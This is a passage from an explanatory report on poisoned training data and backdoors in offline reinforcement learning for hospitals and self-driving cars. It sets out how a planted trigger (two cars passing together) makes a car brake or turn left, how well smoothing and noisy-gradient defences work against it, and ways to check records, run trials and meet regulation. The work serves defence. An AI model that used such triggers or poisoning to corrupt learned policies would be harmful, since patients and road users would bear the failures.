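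Unlike COPA's guarantee for total reward, this one does not require every action to have a completely predictable result, so it suits medicine better, where patients respond differently to the same treatment. But a guarantee of keeping half the reward is weak for a hospital. If 80 percent of patients would survive under the clean policy, survival could fall to 40 percent and the guarantee would still hold. The guarantee also concerns the average over many noisy training runs, so a particular run could do worse.

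A guarantee about average reward gives little protection against a backdoor, because the policy may earn nearly its full reward until the trigger appears. Liu and colleagues also certify individual actions, which is more relevant to backdoors, but a developer would have to check the policy's action in a situation that contains the trigger.

### Defences against the multi-vehicle backdoor

Chen and colleagues tested two defences against their backdoor, in which the target car suddenly turns left or brakes when two cars pass it together. Neither defence requires the developer to know the trigger. Trajectory smoothing evens out the recorded movements before training, so unusual patterns have less effect. Noisy gradient training limits the size of corrections to the network and adds random noise to them.

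| Map | Planted action | Failed trips with no defence | With smoothing | With noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Sudden braking | 100% | 21% | 100% |
| Medium | Sudden braking | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Hard | Sudden braking | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| Easy | Sudden left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium | Sudden left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hard | Sudden left turn | 100% | 100% | 100% |

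Smoothing greatly reduced the harm from planted braking. On the easy map, it raised the average reward with the trigger from 35 to 319, compared with 388 for a program trained on clean data. Smoothing did not prevent any failures from planted turns, though the car got slightly further before failing. Chen and colleagues suggest that it works poorly on turns because they involve both steering and speed. A developer would also have to make sure that smoothing did not blur genuine emergency manoeuvres, which are rare and important.

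Noisy gradient training probably failed because the poisoned records did not cause abnormally large corrections. This failure does not contradict the result of Liu and colleagues, whose differential privacy method uses the same basic technique. A mathematical guarantee covers only a limited number of altered records, and Chen and colleagues poisoned 10 percent of the data.

Many older defences look for a fixed patch in an image, so they do not apply to a trigger made of moving cars. Detection was unreliable in the BAFFLE experiments even when the trigger was a fixed patch.

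Crude attacks are easier to stop. Zhao and colleagues note that pessimistic learners can filter out poisoned records that lie far from the rest of the data. Subtler attacks can still get through, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that searching for outliers is not enough. They recommend estimating values more robustly and using models that estimate the uncertainty in their predictions of what happens next.

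### Checking the records themselves

A false entry can look exactly like a true one, so a developer needs evidence from outside the dataset, or at least evidence that nobody has changed the data.

A tamper-evident log makes it possible to detect changes to entries after they are stored. With each entry, the computer stores a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone later alters or deletes an entry, the codes no longer match. The hospital must keep a copy of the latest code where people who can edit the log cannot reach it, because otherwise an intruder could recalculate all the codes. The log would reveal that someone had changed five deaths to survivals in an archive, but not that a nurse had entered a false dose or that a car had misread a sign before storing the reading.

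Comparing separate records can catch some errors of this kind. A pump's log can show that it delivered half the dose written on the chart, and camera images can show that a car was not on the street its satellite receiver reported. But the second record must be independent of the person who falsified the first. Suppose a nurse takes 2 mg of a painkiller from the pharmacy, gives the patient 1 mg, steals the rest and writes 2 mg on the chart. The pharmacy record and the chart agree, even though the patient received only half the dose. Measuring the drug in the patient's blood might reveal the theft.

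Checking everything this carefully would take too long, but even a small verified subset can help with training. *dataRLsec* (2026) describes a form of imitation learning that compares how common each kind of behaviour is in a few trusted trajectories and in the full dataset, and gives more weight to records that resemble the trusted ones. The method resisted several kinds of poisoning on simulated robots. According to the paper, clean trajectories are not always available, and very carefully designed attacks could still cause problems.

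Random checks can easily miss a few false records, so a hospital should verify some records of every treatment the policy recommends and give priority to recommendations based on few patients.

Developers can also retrain a policy without the data from one hospital or supplier at a time. If a recommendation disappears when one supplier's data are left out, the developer knows which records to examine first. Training one policy for each supplier could also improve COPA's vote, because a dishonest supplier could falsify all of its records and still control only one vote. However, hospitals treat different kinds of patients, so policies trained on accurate records might legitimately recommend different treatments.

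### Trials before release

A supervised trial tests the finished policy under real conditions, so it can reveal harm even if every stored record is false. In the example where 60 percent of patients survive on treatment A and 50 percent on treatment B, a trial with roughly 400 patients in each group would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Doctors could overrule the policy during the trial, and a safety board could stop it early.

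For cars, the equivalent is to drive with a trained safety driver on a limited set of roads. Before that, a developer can run the new policy without letting it control the car and compare its choices with the driver's. This would expose many bad decisions safely, but it would not show how other drivers react to the way the policy drives.

Trials are much less likely to reveal a backdoor. If a trigger occurs by chance in one of every 10,000 cases, a trial of 300 cases has only about a 3 percent chance of including it. Testing therefore has to deliberately include unusual situations, such as two cars passing at once or a single laboratory value that does not fit the others. Nobody can test every trigger, so a developer still needs to control who can alter the training data.

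### What the law requires

Regulators have begun to treat false data as a security problem, but most existing rules focus on the finished product. In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must have a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses, and processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA's final but nonbinding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, recommends that devices check the integrity of incoming data and log security events. The FDA named data poisoning more directly in a January 2025 draft guidance on devices that use AI.

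UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to run a certified system for managing cybersecurity risks, including risks from suppliers. The threats it lists include false satellite-navigation messages and falsified driving data, such as a vehicle's speed and direction. Either could put false records into a driving dataset, but the regulation sets no specific rules for training data. It has been in force since January 2021. The European Union has applied it to all new cars since July 2024, but the United States does not apply it.

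The most specific rule is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. Article 10 adds that the data must be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. As adopted in 2024, the Act covers AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body, but as of late 2026 these duties do not yet apply to them. The Act set the start date for such devices as August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules for AI in vehicles.
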